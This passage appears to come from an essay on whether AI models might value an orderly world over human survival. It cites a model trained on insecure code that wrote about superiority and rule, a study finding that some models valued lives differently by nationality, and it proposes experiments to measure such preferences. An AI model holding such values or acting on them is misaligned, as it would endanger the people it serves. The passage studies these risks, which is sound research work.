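No published study seems to have directly tested the newcomer's guess that a tidy-minded machine would prefer an orderly world to one with people in it, or would remove people for being inefficient. Nor does any seem to have directly measured how much AI models value the survival of humanity as a whole. The hostile statements don't support the guess either, since the model trained on insecure code wrote about superiority and rule, not mess or waste.

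The closest work is *Utility Engineering* (2025), in which Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a scale of values to their answers. They found that more capable models chose more consistently, and that some models valued people's lives differently depending on their nationality. The finding about nationality is uncomfortable, but it concerns trade-offs between groups of people, not a preference for human extinction. Making a model choose between two outcomes can also make it appear to have a preference when it would otherwise have said it had none.

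The same method could measure D and V more directly. Researchers could ask models to compare a quiet, perfectly regular planet with an inhabited one. They could vary how much energy or computing power the empty planet would provide, and check whether rewording the questions changed the answers. They would also have to check the answers against the models' behaviour, since a model can state a preference it would never act on.
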